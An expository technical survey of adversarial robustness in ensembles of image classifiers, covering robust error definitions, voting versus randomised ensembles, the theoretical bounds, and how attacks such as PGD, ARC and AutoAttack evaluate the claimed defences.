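# Adversarial robustness of ensembles and its generalisation to unseen data

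## Perturbation sets, adversarial accuracy and ensembles

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. It is adversarially robust to the extent that its labels stay correct when someone slightly alters the inputs to cause mistakes. An ensemble is a classifier that combines the predictions of several others into one. Researchers have used ensembles since the 1990s to make predictions on unaltered inputs more accurate, and since about 2017 they have asked whether ensembles also improve adversarial robustness.

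Much of the work uses small photographs. CIFAR-10, a standard collection, has 60,000 of them, each belonging to one of ten classes, such as cat, ship or truck. A learning algorithm receives 50,000 labelled pictures, the training set, and adjusts the parameters of a classifier (usually a neural network) until it labels most of them correctly. The other 10,000, the test set, are not used in training, so accuracy on them estimates how well the classifier will do on new pictures of the same kind. In the theory, every pair of a picture x and its label y is an independent draw from an unknown probability distribution D, and "new data" means further draws from D.

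A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If an attacker can raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range, a picture of a cat normally still looks like the same cat to a person. This limit is called an l-infinity bound of 8/255. The l-infinity distance between two pictures is the largest difference at any single colour value, with the values rescaled here to run from 0 to 1. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses this bound for CIFAR-10.

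An ordinary network has no resistance to attacks even within this limit. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report a network of a common type that labelled 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 0% under attack at 8/255. This weakness has been known for over a decade. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a hardly perceptible change, chosen to increase a network's error as much as possible, was enough to change the label it gave. The same change could also fool a second network that had learned from different pictures, which matters for ensembles because one change may fool several members.

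A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that the search can take very little computation. Its attack computes whether raising or lowering each value in the picture would increase the network's loss (a number that measures how badly the prediction fits the true label). It then moves every value by the same small amount in the direction that increases the loss. One network mislabelled 89.4% of the pictures made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

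### When an example counts as wrong

The perturbation set of x, written U(x), is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may present. For the cat, it contains every picture whose values all lie within 8/255 of the original's. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) requires only that U(x) be non-empty, so the same definitions would cover rotated pictures or a malicious file padded with harmless bytes. An adversarial example for a classifier f is a member z of U(x) that f misclassifies, meaning f(z) ≠ y.

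The robust error of f comes in two versions:

- on a sample S of n labelled examples, R(f; S) = the share of the pairs (x, y) in S for which *some* z in U(x) has f(z) ≠ y;
- on the distribution, R(f; D) = the probability that a fresh pair (x, y) from D has *some* z in U(x) with f(z) ≠ y.

Adversarial accuracy is one minus robust error. If U(x) contains nothing but x itself, both quantities reduce to ordinary error. Everything that makes robustness harder than accuracy sits in the word "some", as a small invented case makes plain. Suppose each perturbation set held just four pictures, the original and three altered versions, and a classifier gave these labels:

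| True label | Original | Version A | Version B | Version C | The example counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | right |
| ship | ship | ship | truck | ship | wrong |
| dog | dog | cat | dog | dog | wrong |
| frog | frog | frog | frog | frog | right |
| truck | automobile | truck | truck | truck | wrong |

Seventeen of the twenty predictions are correct, or 85%. Ordinary accuracy, which counts only the originals, is 80%. Adversarial accuracy is 40%, because an example counts as correct only if the predictions for all its versions are correct. The attacker chooses which version to present, so an average over versions would measure resistance to random noise, which is a much weaker property.

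Real perturbation sets are far too large to check in full. If colour values are whole numbers and none is near the ends of the scale, each of the 3,072 numbers in the cat picture can take 17 values, which gives about 10^3780 pictures. Researchers therefore run attack programs that search for a picture the model misclassifies. Salvatore and colleagues point out that accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound on the true figure, since a better attack might find misclassified pictures that the first one missed.

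An adversarial accuracy also means little without its perturbation set. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the robust models listed on RobustBench. The 98 CIFAR-10 models in the 8/255 setting averaged 53.44% adversarial accuracy. Another 20, which faced changes of at most 0.5 in l2 distance (the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures, treated as lists of numbers), averaged 76.36%. Robustness is still incomplete and comes with some loss of ordinary accuracy. The best model at 8/255 reached 75.28% adversarial accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered pictures correctly.

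Perfect adversarial accuracy may not be the right target at this bound. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a network with 73.71% adversarial accuracy. Human judges also mislabelled many of the altered images that still fooled it. Some members of U(x) apparently no longer show what the label says, so the definition counts some outputs as errors that are arguably not mistakes.

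### Adversarial training and its idealised form

The most successful way to make a single network robust is to train it on attacks against itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as a min-max problem. With θ for the network's parameters and L for the loss, the aim is to find

min over θ of the average, over (x, y) from D, of [ max over z in U(x) of L(θ, z, y) ].

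The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause on the current network by replacing x with an allowed version of it. The outer minimum is the trainer's choice of parameters that make this worst loss small. In practice, training alternates between the two problems. For each batch of pictures, the training program moves every picture several small steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling it back into U(x) whenever a step leaves the set. This procedure is called projected gradient descent. The program then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the altered batch.

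The loss has many separate peaks within U(x), so whether this method solves the inner problem has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five examples and found that the peaks it reached had very similar heights. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients would find a much worse case, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. They also found that robust networks need considerably more capacity than ordinary ones.

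Theorists work with a simpler object, the robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM). This is a rule that takes a training sample S and a class of classifiers F (say, all networks of a given shape) and returns a member of F with the smallest R(f; S). Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, treat RERM as the formal version of adversarial training. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, regards adversarial training as a heuristic for RERM.

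Adversarial training lowers a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, its attack may miss the worst z, and its parameter updates may settle on a network that is not the best in the class. RERM is an idealisation without these defects, so if an RERM still does badly on new data, weak attacks and poor optimisation cannot be the explanation. However, several classifiers in F may tie for the lowest robust error on S. RERM may return any of them, and they may behave differently on pictures outside S.

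### Building and combining the members

An ensemble helps little if its members all make the same mistakes, so most methods for building one make the members differ. The simplest method trains several networks independently on the same data, each from its own random starting parameters, perhaps with small differences in architecture.

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, also varies the training data. For each member, it draws m examples at random, with replacement, from a training set of m examples and trains the member on the result. The probability that a particular example is never drawn is (1 − 1/m)^m, which is close to 1/e, or 36.8%, when m is large. *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives 63.2% as the average share of the training data used to train each member. For CIFAR-10,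 that is about 31,600 different pictures out of 50,000, many of them repeated.

Boosting trains the members one after another, and each new member focuses on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. This makes the members complementary by design, but they cannot be trained in parallel, as they can with bagging.

Ensembles differ in how they turn many predictions into one. A majority vote outputs the label that most members choose. Another method averages the members' scores, usually the probabilities they assign to each label, and outputs the label with the highest average. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) uses the common names "hard voting" and "soft voting" for these methods. Both can give some members more weight than others. A randomised ensemble instead draws one member at random for each prediction and outputs that member's label.

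The three rules can give different predictions for the same input. For example, three members might assign "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4, and the rest to "dog". The majority vote is dog, because two of the three members give dog the higher probability. Averaging gives cat, whose mean probability is 0.57. Picking one member uniformly at random gives dog with probability 2/3.

They differ in cost too. Voting and averaging have to run every member, so the computation per prediction grows in proportion to their number, as *On Defining Neural Averaging* (2025) notes. A random draw runs only one. That saving is much of its appeal to Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, who also spell out what robust error means when the classifier itself is random. In their definition the attacker knows the members and the probability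 of drawing each, but must fix the altered input before the draw takes place. The robust error on (x, y) is then

max over z in U(x) of the total probability of the members that mislabel z.

An example can therefore count as one third wrong. The earlier definition also applies to a vote or an average, with the whole ensemble in place of f. In every case all members receive the same z, so an attacker who can fool each member with a different picture may still be unable to fool the vote.

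### Early hopes and two open questions

Early optimism about ensembles came from the observation that an attack on one network often left others unharmed. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and described their paper as the first to propose ensembles as a defence in their own right. They trained ten networks at a time and averaged their probabilities. On CIFAR-10, bagging raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 78.15% for a single network to 84.15%. Under a one-step attack with a bound of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, accuracy was 18.22% for a single network and 35.71% for the ensemble. Under an attack of eight smaller steps with a bound of 0.02, the figures were 12.80% and 71.66%. Ensembles therefore seemed to be a defence that improved ordinary accuracy instead of reducing it.

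The 71.66% came from an attack that followed the average gradient of all ten networks. When the attack followed the gradient of just one network, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 56.15%. An attacker who knows all ten networks can choose the single-network attack, so the ensemble's true adversarial accuracy was at most 56.15%. Strauss and colleagues suggested that the ten gradients pointed towards different maxima and blocked one another. If so, the higher figure reflects a search that got stuck, and gives little evidence about whether adversarial examples existed.

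Later work supports this suspicion. In *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that stronger attacks defeated many ensemble defences, defeat another themselves, and call the design of robust ensembles largely unsolved. Evidence from other fields is still mixed. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites work in which ensembles did no better under attack than single models. So it is still unclear whether combining classifiers raises adversarial accuracy, and under what conditions.

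A separate question, which arises even for a single classifier, is whether adversarial accuracy on the training data holds on new data, and if not, why. Training can only lower R(f; S), the robust error on the training examples, but what matters in use is R(f; D). For ordinary error, the two tend to be close once the sample is large enough for the class of classifiers. For robust error, as Montasser and colleagues note, experiments have found a large gap even where the ordinary errors were similar, and prolonged adversarial training can widen it, an effect known as robust overfitting. Ensembles can help here too. In 2026 Montasser proved that a majority vote over RERMs, each trained on its own random resample of the data, can achieve low robust error on new data in cases where a single RERM fails.

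## When an ensemble is more robust than its members

A member's adversarial accuracy measures whether an attacker can fool it somewhere in U(x), but not which inputs fool it. Those inputs matter for an ensemble because all members receive the same altered input. A vote or an average fails on an example if any single z in U(x) fools it, and an ensemble that picks a member at random fails in proportion to the number of members that the worst single z fools. The members' adversarial accuracies therefore don't determine the adversarial accuracy of any of these three ensembles. Below, the M members have equal weight, and a tie with the true label counts as an error.

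### Failing separately and failing together

Suppose the attacker can present one of three altered versions of a picture, and each of three members mislabels exactly one of them:

| Version presented | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority vote | Chance that a random draw is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | wrong | right | right | right | 1/3 |
| z₂ | right | wrong | right | right | 1/3 |
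| z₃ | right | right | wrong | right | 1/3 |

Each member has adversarial accuracy 0 on this picture, since the attacker can pick the version that fools it. The vote has adversarial accuracy 1, and a uniform random draw has an expected accuracy of 2/3. Averaging the scores can give the right or wrong label. With two labels, if the mistaken member gives the true label a probability of 0.1 and the other two give it 0.6, the mean is 0.43 and the prediction is wrong. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9, the mean is 0.73 and the prediction is right.

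Members can also fail together. Take four pictures, two possible labels, and three members that err in pairs, with both members of a pair mislabelling the same altered version:

| Picture | Members that err at a shared version | Majority vote | Chance that a random draw is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | wrong | 2/3 |
| 2 | B and C | wrong | 2/3 |
| 3 | A and C | wrong | 2/3 |
| 4 | none | right | 0 |

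Each member is robustly wrong on two of the four pictures, so its adversarial accuracy is 50%. The vote is wrong on three, so its accuracy is 25%, while a random draw has 50%. If the two members of each pair instead err at different versions of the picture and nothing else changes, each member still has 50%, but the vote rises to 100% and the random draw to 75%. The members' accuracies alone therefore don't determine whether voting halves adversarial accuracy or doubles it.

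Averaging can do even more damage, because a confident mistake can outweigh a less confident correct answer. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) construct two linear classifiers and two examples for which this happens. One classifier gives the true label a score of +1 on the first example and −3 on the second, and the other classifier has these scores reversed. A positive score means a correct label, and the allowed perturbations are too small to change any sign. If the two examples are equally common, each classifier has 50% adversarial accuracy. The mean score is −1 on both examples, so the averaged ensemble has 0% accuracy even without an attack. An ensemble that picks a member at random cannot have lower adversarial accuracy than its worst member. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that the example rules out a worst-case guarantee for averaging but does not show that averaging is inherently more vulnerable.

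### The order of the quantifiers

The tables differ in one respect, which is easiest to see in symbols. Write 1[f_i(z) ≠ y] for a quantity that is 1 if member i mislabels z and 0 otherwise. For every example,

max over z of (1/M) Σ_i 1[f_i(z) ≠ y] ≤ (1/M) Σ_i max over z of 1[f_i(z) ≠ y].

On the left, the attacker picks one z for all members, and we count the members that err on it. On the right, the attacker picks a separate z for each member, and we count the members that err on at least one version. The left side cannot be larger, because any member that errs on the shared z is also counted on the right. It can be much smaller. For the picture with three altered versions, the left side is 1/3 and the right side is 1.

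Testing members one at a time measures the right side, but the outcome of a vote or a random draw depends on the left. Montasser's proof about voting uses this difference. He considers RERMs trained on independent random samples. As the samples grow, the right side need not shrink, but he shows that the left side, averaged over new examples, shrinks towards zero.

The inequality also limits how much harm a vote can do. Suppose a majority vote is wrong on an example. Then at some z in U(x) at least half the members err, because if more than half had chosen y, y would have won. So the left side is at least 1/2, and twice the left side is at least 1. If the vote is right, its error is 0 and twice the left side is certainly no smaller. Taking the mean over all examples gives

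robust error of the vote ≤ 2 × robust error of the random draw ≤ 2 × mean robust error of the members.

The argument holds for any members, data, perturbation set and number of labels. For an odd number M of members, the vote is wrong only if at least (M + 1)/2 members are wrong, so the factor is 2M/(M + 1), which is below 2. For three members the factor is 1.5, and the four-picture case reaches it, with a mean member error of 1/2 and a vote error of 3/4.

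The bound is more useful when the members are already robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri use it at the end of a proof to combine classifiers whose average robust error is already small, so doubling that error matters little. The bound is much weaker for present-day image classifiers. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 models have an average robust accuracy of 53.44%, and for a vote over members with that average, the bound guarantees a robust accuracy of only about 7%. The members' robust errors give no lower bound on the vote's robust error, which can be zero even when every member's is 1.

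### The case for drawing at random

One argument for drawing a classifier at random, instead of taking a vote, is that an attacker who knows exactly which classifier will answer can tailor the perturbation to it. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) models this as a game in which a defender chooses a classifier, an attacker chooses how to move the inputs, and the attacker gains what the defender loses. The attacker also incurs a small penalty, either for each input moved or for the distance moved, and so does not move any input that it cannot push across the boundary between labels.

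If neither side randomises, this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of choices that both sides would keep. The attacker's best reply to a classifier is to move inputs that lie near the boundary across it. The defender's best reply to that attack is to relabel the region where the moved inputs end up. The attacker then has to change the attack to suit the new classifier.

Pinot and colleagues proved that mixing any deterministic classifier h₁ with a second classifier h₂ improves on h₁ alone in this game. Here h₂ is the best reply to the optimal attack on h₁, and the defender draws h₁ with a suitably high probability. In their illustration, an attacker can fool the ordinary classifier on eight points, and adversarial training reduces this to seven. If the defender instead picks the ordinary classifier or h₂ with equal probability, six of the eight attacks succeed only half the time, and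 three new attacks also succeed half the time. The expected number of successful attacks is then 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

Their practical method takes the same approach. It trains one network adversarially, trains a second in the ordinary way on adversarial examples against the first, and then chooses between them at random, using the adversarially trained network 80% of the time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reported 55% adversarial accuracy, against 42% for adversarial training alone, while ordinary accuracy fell only from 83% to 80%. The attack had access to both networks and the probability of choosing each, and it ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on the expected loss.

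### The re-evaluation

Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag, in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, traced the improvement to that attack. If an ensemble has two linear classifiers whose boundaries lie in different directions from x, a step towards either boundary fools one classifier, and hence the random draw half the time. The gradient of the expected loss is a weighted sum of the two directions, so the attack moves between them and may reach the limit of U(x) without crossing either boundary. In effect, it attacks a third linear classifier outside the ensemble. They proved that the attack can therefore miss existing adversarial examples, which is a form of gradient masking.

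Their replacement, called ARC, goes through the members one by one. For each member it estimates the nearest boundary and the direction to it, and adds a step in that direction to the current perturbation. It keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear classifiers with two labels, they proved that ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists and all members label the original correctly. They then rebuilt Pinot and colleagues' ensembles on several datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and ImageNet (larger photographs). Adversarial accuracy, in per cent, was as follows, with a bound of 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 elsewhere:

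| Dataset and type of network | Single adversarially trained network | Randomised pair, gradient of expected loss | Randomised pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 53.55 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 22.29 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
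| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 24.33 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

An apparent gain of 15 points for the smallest CIFAR-10 network became a loss of five under ARC. The comparison is not quite fair, since the single networks faced ordinary projected gradient descent instead of ARC. In another experiment, which removes this doubt, they varied the probability of drawing each network and attacked every mixture with ARC. The best choice was always to use the adversarially trained network alone. Zhang and colleagues independently defeated the same defence.

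Restarting the older attack from ten random points raised the ensemble's measured accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%, although restarts normally make an attack stronger. The restarts found higher expected losses than a single random start, but an attack can reach a high expected loss without fooling a large share of the members.

Dbouk and Shanbhag also drew at random from three networks that other researchers had trained to have different weaknesses. Each network withstood about 87% of the attacks aimed at the others but none of those aimed at itself. The ARC attack reduced the ensemble's robust accuracy to 14.88%, even though these results look like the case of three members with separate weak points, where a random draw scores 2/3. If an attack aimed at A fails against B, this shows only that one particular perturbation does not fool both. Another perturbation in U(x) may well do so.

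### When a random draw can help

The failure of one method leaves open whether others could work. In 2023 Dbouk and Shanbhag answered this completely for two members. Let η₁ and η₂ be their robust errors. Every example falls into one of five groups, according to which members the attacker can fool:

- both members, but only with different perturbations (a fraction q of all examples);
- both members with the same perturbation;
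- only the first member;
- only the second member;
- neither member.

If the defender draws the first member with probability α, an example in the group with fraction q costs max(α, 1 − α), because the attacker targets the likelier member. Examples in the other groups cost 1, α, 1 − α and 0 respectively. The total is made of straight lines with a single kink, at α = 1/2, so its minimum lies at 0, 1/2 or 1. Drawing uniformly gives a robust error of (η₁ + η₂ − q)/2, and this beats both members exactly when

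q > |η₁ − η₂|.

A random draw therefore helps only if the members are similarly robust and fail separately on many examples. Otherwise, the defender should always use the better member. Weights such as 0.9 and 0.1, which a search using the older attack favoured, can never be the only optimum.

The same calculation shows that the early results were too high to be correct. The fraction q cannot exceed the smaller of the two errors, so a pair's robust error is at least the better member's error or half the worse member's error, whichever is smaller. In Pinot and colleagues' method, the second network has no adversarial accuracy, so its robust error is 1. Such a pair cannot exceed 50% adversarial accuracy unless the first network does so by itself. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% with a first network at 42%, which is above this limit, so a better attack had to exist, although no one had found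 it yet.

For M members with robust errors η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M, the robust error of a random draw lies between the smallest of the ratios η_k/k and η_M, whatever the probabilities. The members' errors alone give no tighter limits. The lower limit describes the best case, in which no perturbation fools two members. It is attained in the example of the picture with three altered versions, where each member has an error of 1 and a random draw has an error of 1/3. The limits also give a rule of thumb for adding members one at a time, which is that the robust error of member m + 1 should be at most (1 + 1/m) times that of member m. For a second member this is a strict requirement, because one with more than twice the first member's error can only raise the ensemble's error.

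Dbouk and Shanbhag then designed a training method, BARRE, around these conditions. The first member is an ordinary adversarially trained network. Each later one starts from its predecessor's parameters and learns from attacks on the whole randomised ensemble, itself included, so that it does not lose its own robustness. The method also readjusts the drawing probabilities during training. They compared it with the simplest alternative, which trains all members adversarially and independently from different random starts. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an improved version of ARC gave these adversarial accuracies, in per cent:

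| Type of network | Single network | Random draw, independently trained members | Random draw, BARRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (5 members) | 41.99 | 45.77 | 47.35 |
| MobileNetV1 (5 members) | 46.22 | 49.57 | 49.91 |
| ResNet-18 (4 members) | 48.72 | 51.43 | 52.13 |

These ensembles are more robust than their members, at least against the strongest attack tried. Five independently trained ResNet-20 networks each have a robust accuracy between 41.9% and 42.3%, and an ensemble that picks one of them at random reaches 45.77%. Most of the gain needs no special method. BARRE's members are individually weaker, with the last ResNet-20 at 37.01%, but its ensemble does better than the independently trained one because its members' failures overlap less.

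The gains are still far smaller than the theory allows. With five members whose robust errors are about 58%, drawing one at random could in principle reduce the error to 58/5, or under 12%, but the measured error is 54%. Evidently, on most examples where the attacker can fool one network, a single perturbation fools most of the others too.

Running all the members helps little here. Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested ensembles that average their members' scores, trained with a method by Zhang and colleagues. Averaging four ResNet-18 networks reached 52.15%, while picking one of four BARRE networks at random for each prediction reached 52.13% with a quarter of the computation. Dbouk and Shanbhag note that a single larger network, trained adversarially, can match the averaging ensembles in both robustness and computation.

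### Can a deterministic rule do as well?

With a random draw, the same input may get different labels on different occasions. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes how to avoid this by fixing a number of random draws in advance and always outputting their majority vote. If the share of all possible draws that err at a given z is below half by a clear margin, the chance that most of the fixed draws err there falls exponentially with the number of fixed draws. The number of draws needed therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of attacks to be covered, and the resulting classifier has an adversarial loss close to that of the random one.

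A stronger statement holds with two labels. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a randomised ensemble beats every classifier in the class that supplies its members. It also describes a wider set of deterministic classifiers that contains one at least as robust as the ensemble. A short argument shows why such a classifier exists. Let p(z) be the share of members that label z "cat" rather than "dog". A randomly drawn member is wrong on a cat picture with probability 1 − min p and on a dog picture with probability max p, with the minimum and maximum taken over the perturbation set. A deterministic alternative is to answer "cat" if p(z) is greater than a threshold t. Some perturbation makes this rule wrong on the cat picture exactly when t is at least min p. If t is drawn uniformly between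 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1 − min p, and the rule is wrong on the dog picture with probability max p. Averaged over t, the threshold rules have the same robust error as the random draw, so at least one of them does as well or better.

Suppose that in the four-picture case, pictures 1 and 2 show cats and pictures 3 and 4 show dogs. The majority vote has a robust accuracy of 25%, and the random draw has 50%. The rule "cat if at least one member predicts cat" is robustly right on every picture except the third, so its robust accuracy is 75%. However, the defender has to find the right threshold and run every member.

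This seems to contradict Pinot and colleagues, who proved that some mixture beats any deterministic classifier. The difference comes from the penalty they impose on the attacker. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time incurs the same penalty as one that always succeeds, so randomising lowers the attacker's net gain. The standard definition of robust error has no such penalty, and for two labels the advantage of randomising disappears.

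With more labels, the ensemble's advantage can return. Suppose we have pictures of a cat, a dog and a frog, and each pair of pictures has one altered version in common. A deterministic classifier must give each shared version a single label, so it can be robustly right on at most one of the three pictures. Suppose one member labels the cat–dog version "cat", the dog–frog version "dog" and the frog–cat version "frog", and a second member chooses the other label each time. Neither member is robustly right on any of the three pictures. But an ensemble that picks one of them at random with equal probability is right half the time on every shared version, whichever picture it came from. Its adversarial accuracy is 50%, while no deterministic classifier can exceed 33%.

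In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) use graph theory to study problems with more than two labels, and conclude that randomisation can matter a great deal in them. It is less clear how often this applies to photographs. At a bound of 8/255, two pictures share an altered version only if no colour value differs between them by more than 16/255, and pictures of a cat and a frog would seldom be that similar.

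## Measuring an ensemble's adversarial accuracy with attacks

The adversarial accuracies in the last section came from attack programs, and one accuracy fell by 20 points when a better program replaced an older one. Such figures are only upper bounds, because an attack may miss adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender therefore has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker needs only one that does.

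Running several attacks tightens the bound, provided that we count an example as correct only if every attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the ensemble on 40 of 100 pictures, and 25 of these pictures are the same. Each attack alone gives an accuracy of 60%, and so does their average. But 55 pictures now have a known adversarial example, so the true adversarial accuracy is at most 45%.

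### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on neural networks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), the search that adversarial training uses. For an l-infinity bound, each step replaces the current picture z with

Π( z + α · sign(∇L(z, y)) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the colour values, α is the step size, and Π resets any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, to the nearest allowed value. The attack starts at the original picture or at a random point in U(x), takes a fixed number of these steps, often 100 or more, and checks whether the classifier mislabels the result. If it does not, the attack can start again from another random point.

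With a step size of 2/255, a colour value that starts at 100 can reach 108 in four steps. It then stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two common reasons why PGD fails. The first is the fixed step size. If it is poorly chosen, the search gets stuck at a mediocre loss however many steps it takes. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the true label. The network computes this probability from raw scores called logits. With logits of 10, 7 and 4, the top label gets a probability of 0.95. If we multiply the logits by 100, every prediction stays the same, but the probability rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

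In their tests, one CIFAR-10 network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy appeared to be 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack. Other attacks reduced this to 40.22%. Dividing the network's logits by a constant was enough to make PGD much more effective.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein's remedy is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks whose settings are all fixed in advance. RobustBench uses it to rank models. Its parts are:

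- **APGD-CE**, a version of PGD with cross-entropy loss that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the bound and reviews its progress at set checkpoints. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size, it halves the step and returns to the best point so far.
- **APGD-T**, which runs the same search nine times, each time aiming for one of the nine wrong labels with the highest scores. Its loss is a ratio of differences between logits.
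- **FAB-T**, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error, again for nine wrong labels, and succeeds if that change is within the bound.
- **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 per picture, and keeps those that help.

In its simplest form, the ratio loss is

−(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

For logits of 10, 7 and 4, where the true label has the highest logit, the loss is −3/6, or −0.5. It remains −0.5 if we multiply all the logits by 100, so rescaling can't make the gradient vanish. The loss is positive only if the classifier is wrong.

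The results for four CIFAR-10 networks show why the attacks need to differ. The figures are percentages of pictures that survive, at 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031:

| Network | Unaltered | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| B | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 | 66.9 |
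| C | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |

FAB-T found no adversarial examples against network A, while random search found them for most of the pictures. Against network C, FAB-T did better than random search. AutoAttack gave a lower adversarial accuracy than the published figure for all but one of 49 deterministic models, and the gap was more than 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, but do not regard it as the strongest possible attack.

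### What changes when the target is an ensemble

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that an evaluation has very little value unless its attacks are adapted to the defence. Even adapted attacks are often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all of them, although most had already been tested with some adaptive attack. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace careful work on each defence.

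For an ensemble, this work starts with the loss. A majority vote changes only when a member switches labels, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and an attacker has to maximise something smoother. The obvious candidate is the loss of the averaged probabilities, but it can lead to the wrong picture. Suppose three members choose between two labels and an attack can reach two altered versions of a picture:

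| Version | Probabilities of the true label | Mean | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0.55, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.38 | right |
| z₂ | 0.45, 0.45, 0.95 | 0.62 | wrong |

An attack on the averaged probabilities would choose z₁, where the vote is still right, and miss the adversarial example z₂. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and the loss on the averaged probabilities is not consistent for a vote. With two labels and an odd number of members, the members' median lead of the true label over the other label would be a better basis for the attack, because the vote is wrong exactly when that median is negative. But the median's gradient depends on only one member at a time.

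An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. EMPIR is a majority vote over three networks that store their numbers at different precisions. The EMPIR paper reported 13.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the averaged probabilities rather than the vote, using 100 steps of PGD, and reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a bound of 0.031, less than a third as large. When such an attack fails, however, the inconsistent loss may be the reason.

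If an ensemble averages its members' scores, the attack should use the same average. When the scores are logits, which have no upper limit, an attacker may succeed by making one member extremely confident in a wrong label. Averaging probabilities limits each member's influence, because no probability can exceed 1, but members that are nearly certain contribute almost no gradient.

Some ensembles contain steps with no useful gradient, such as rounding or sorting. Athalye and colleagues run the real defence when computing predictions, and replace the step with a similar smooth function only when computing gradients. An ensemble of decision trees has no step that can be approximated this way, because its output is constant over whole regions of inputs, so attackers use methods that need only scores or labels.

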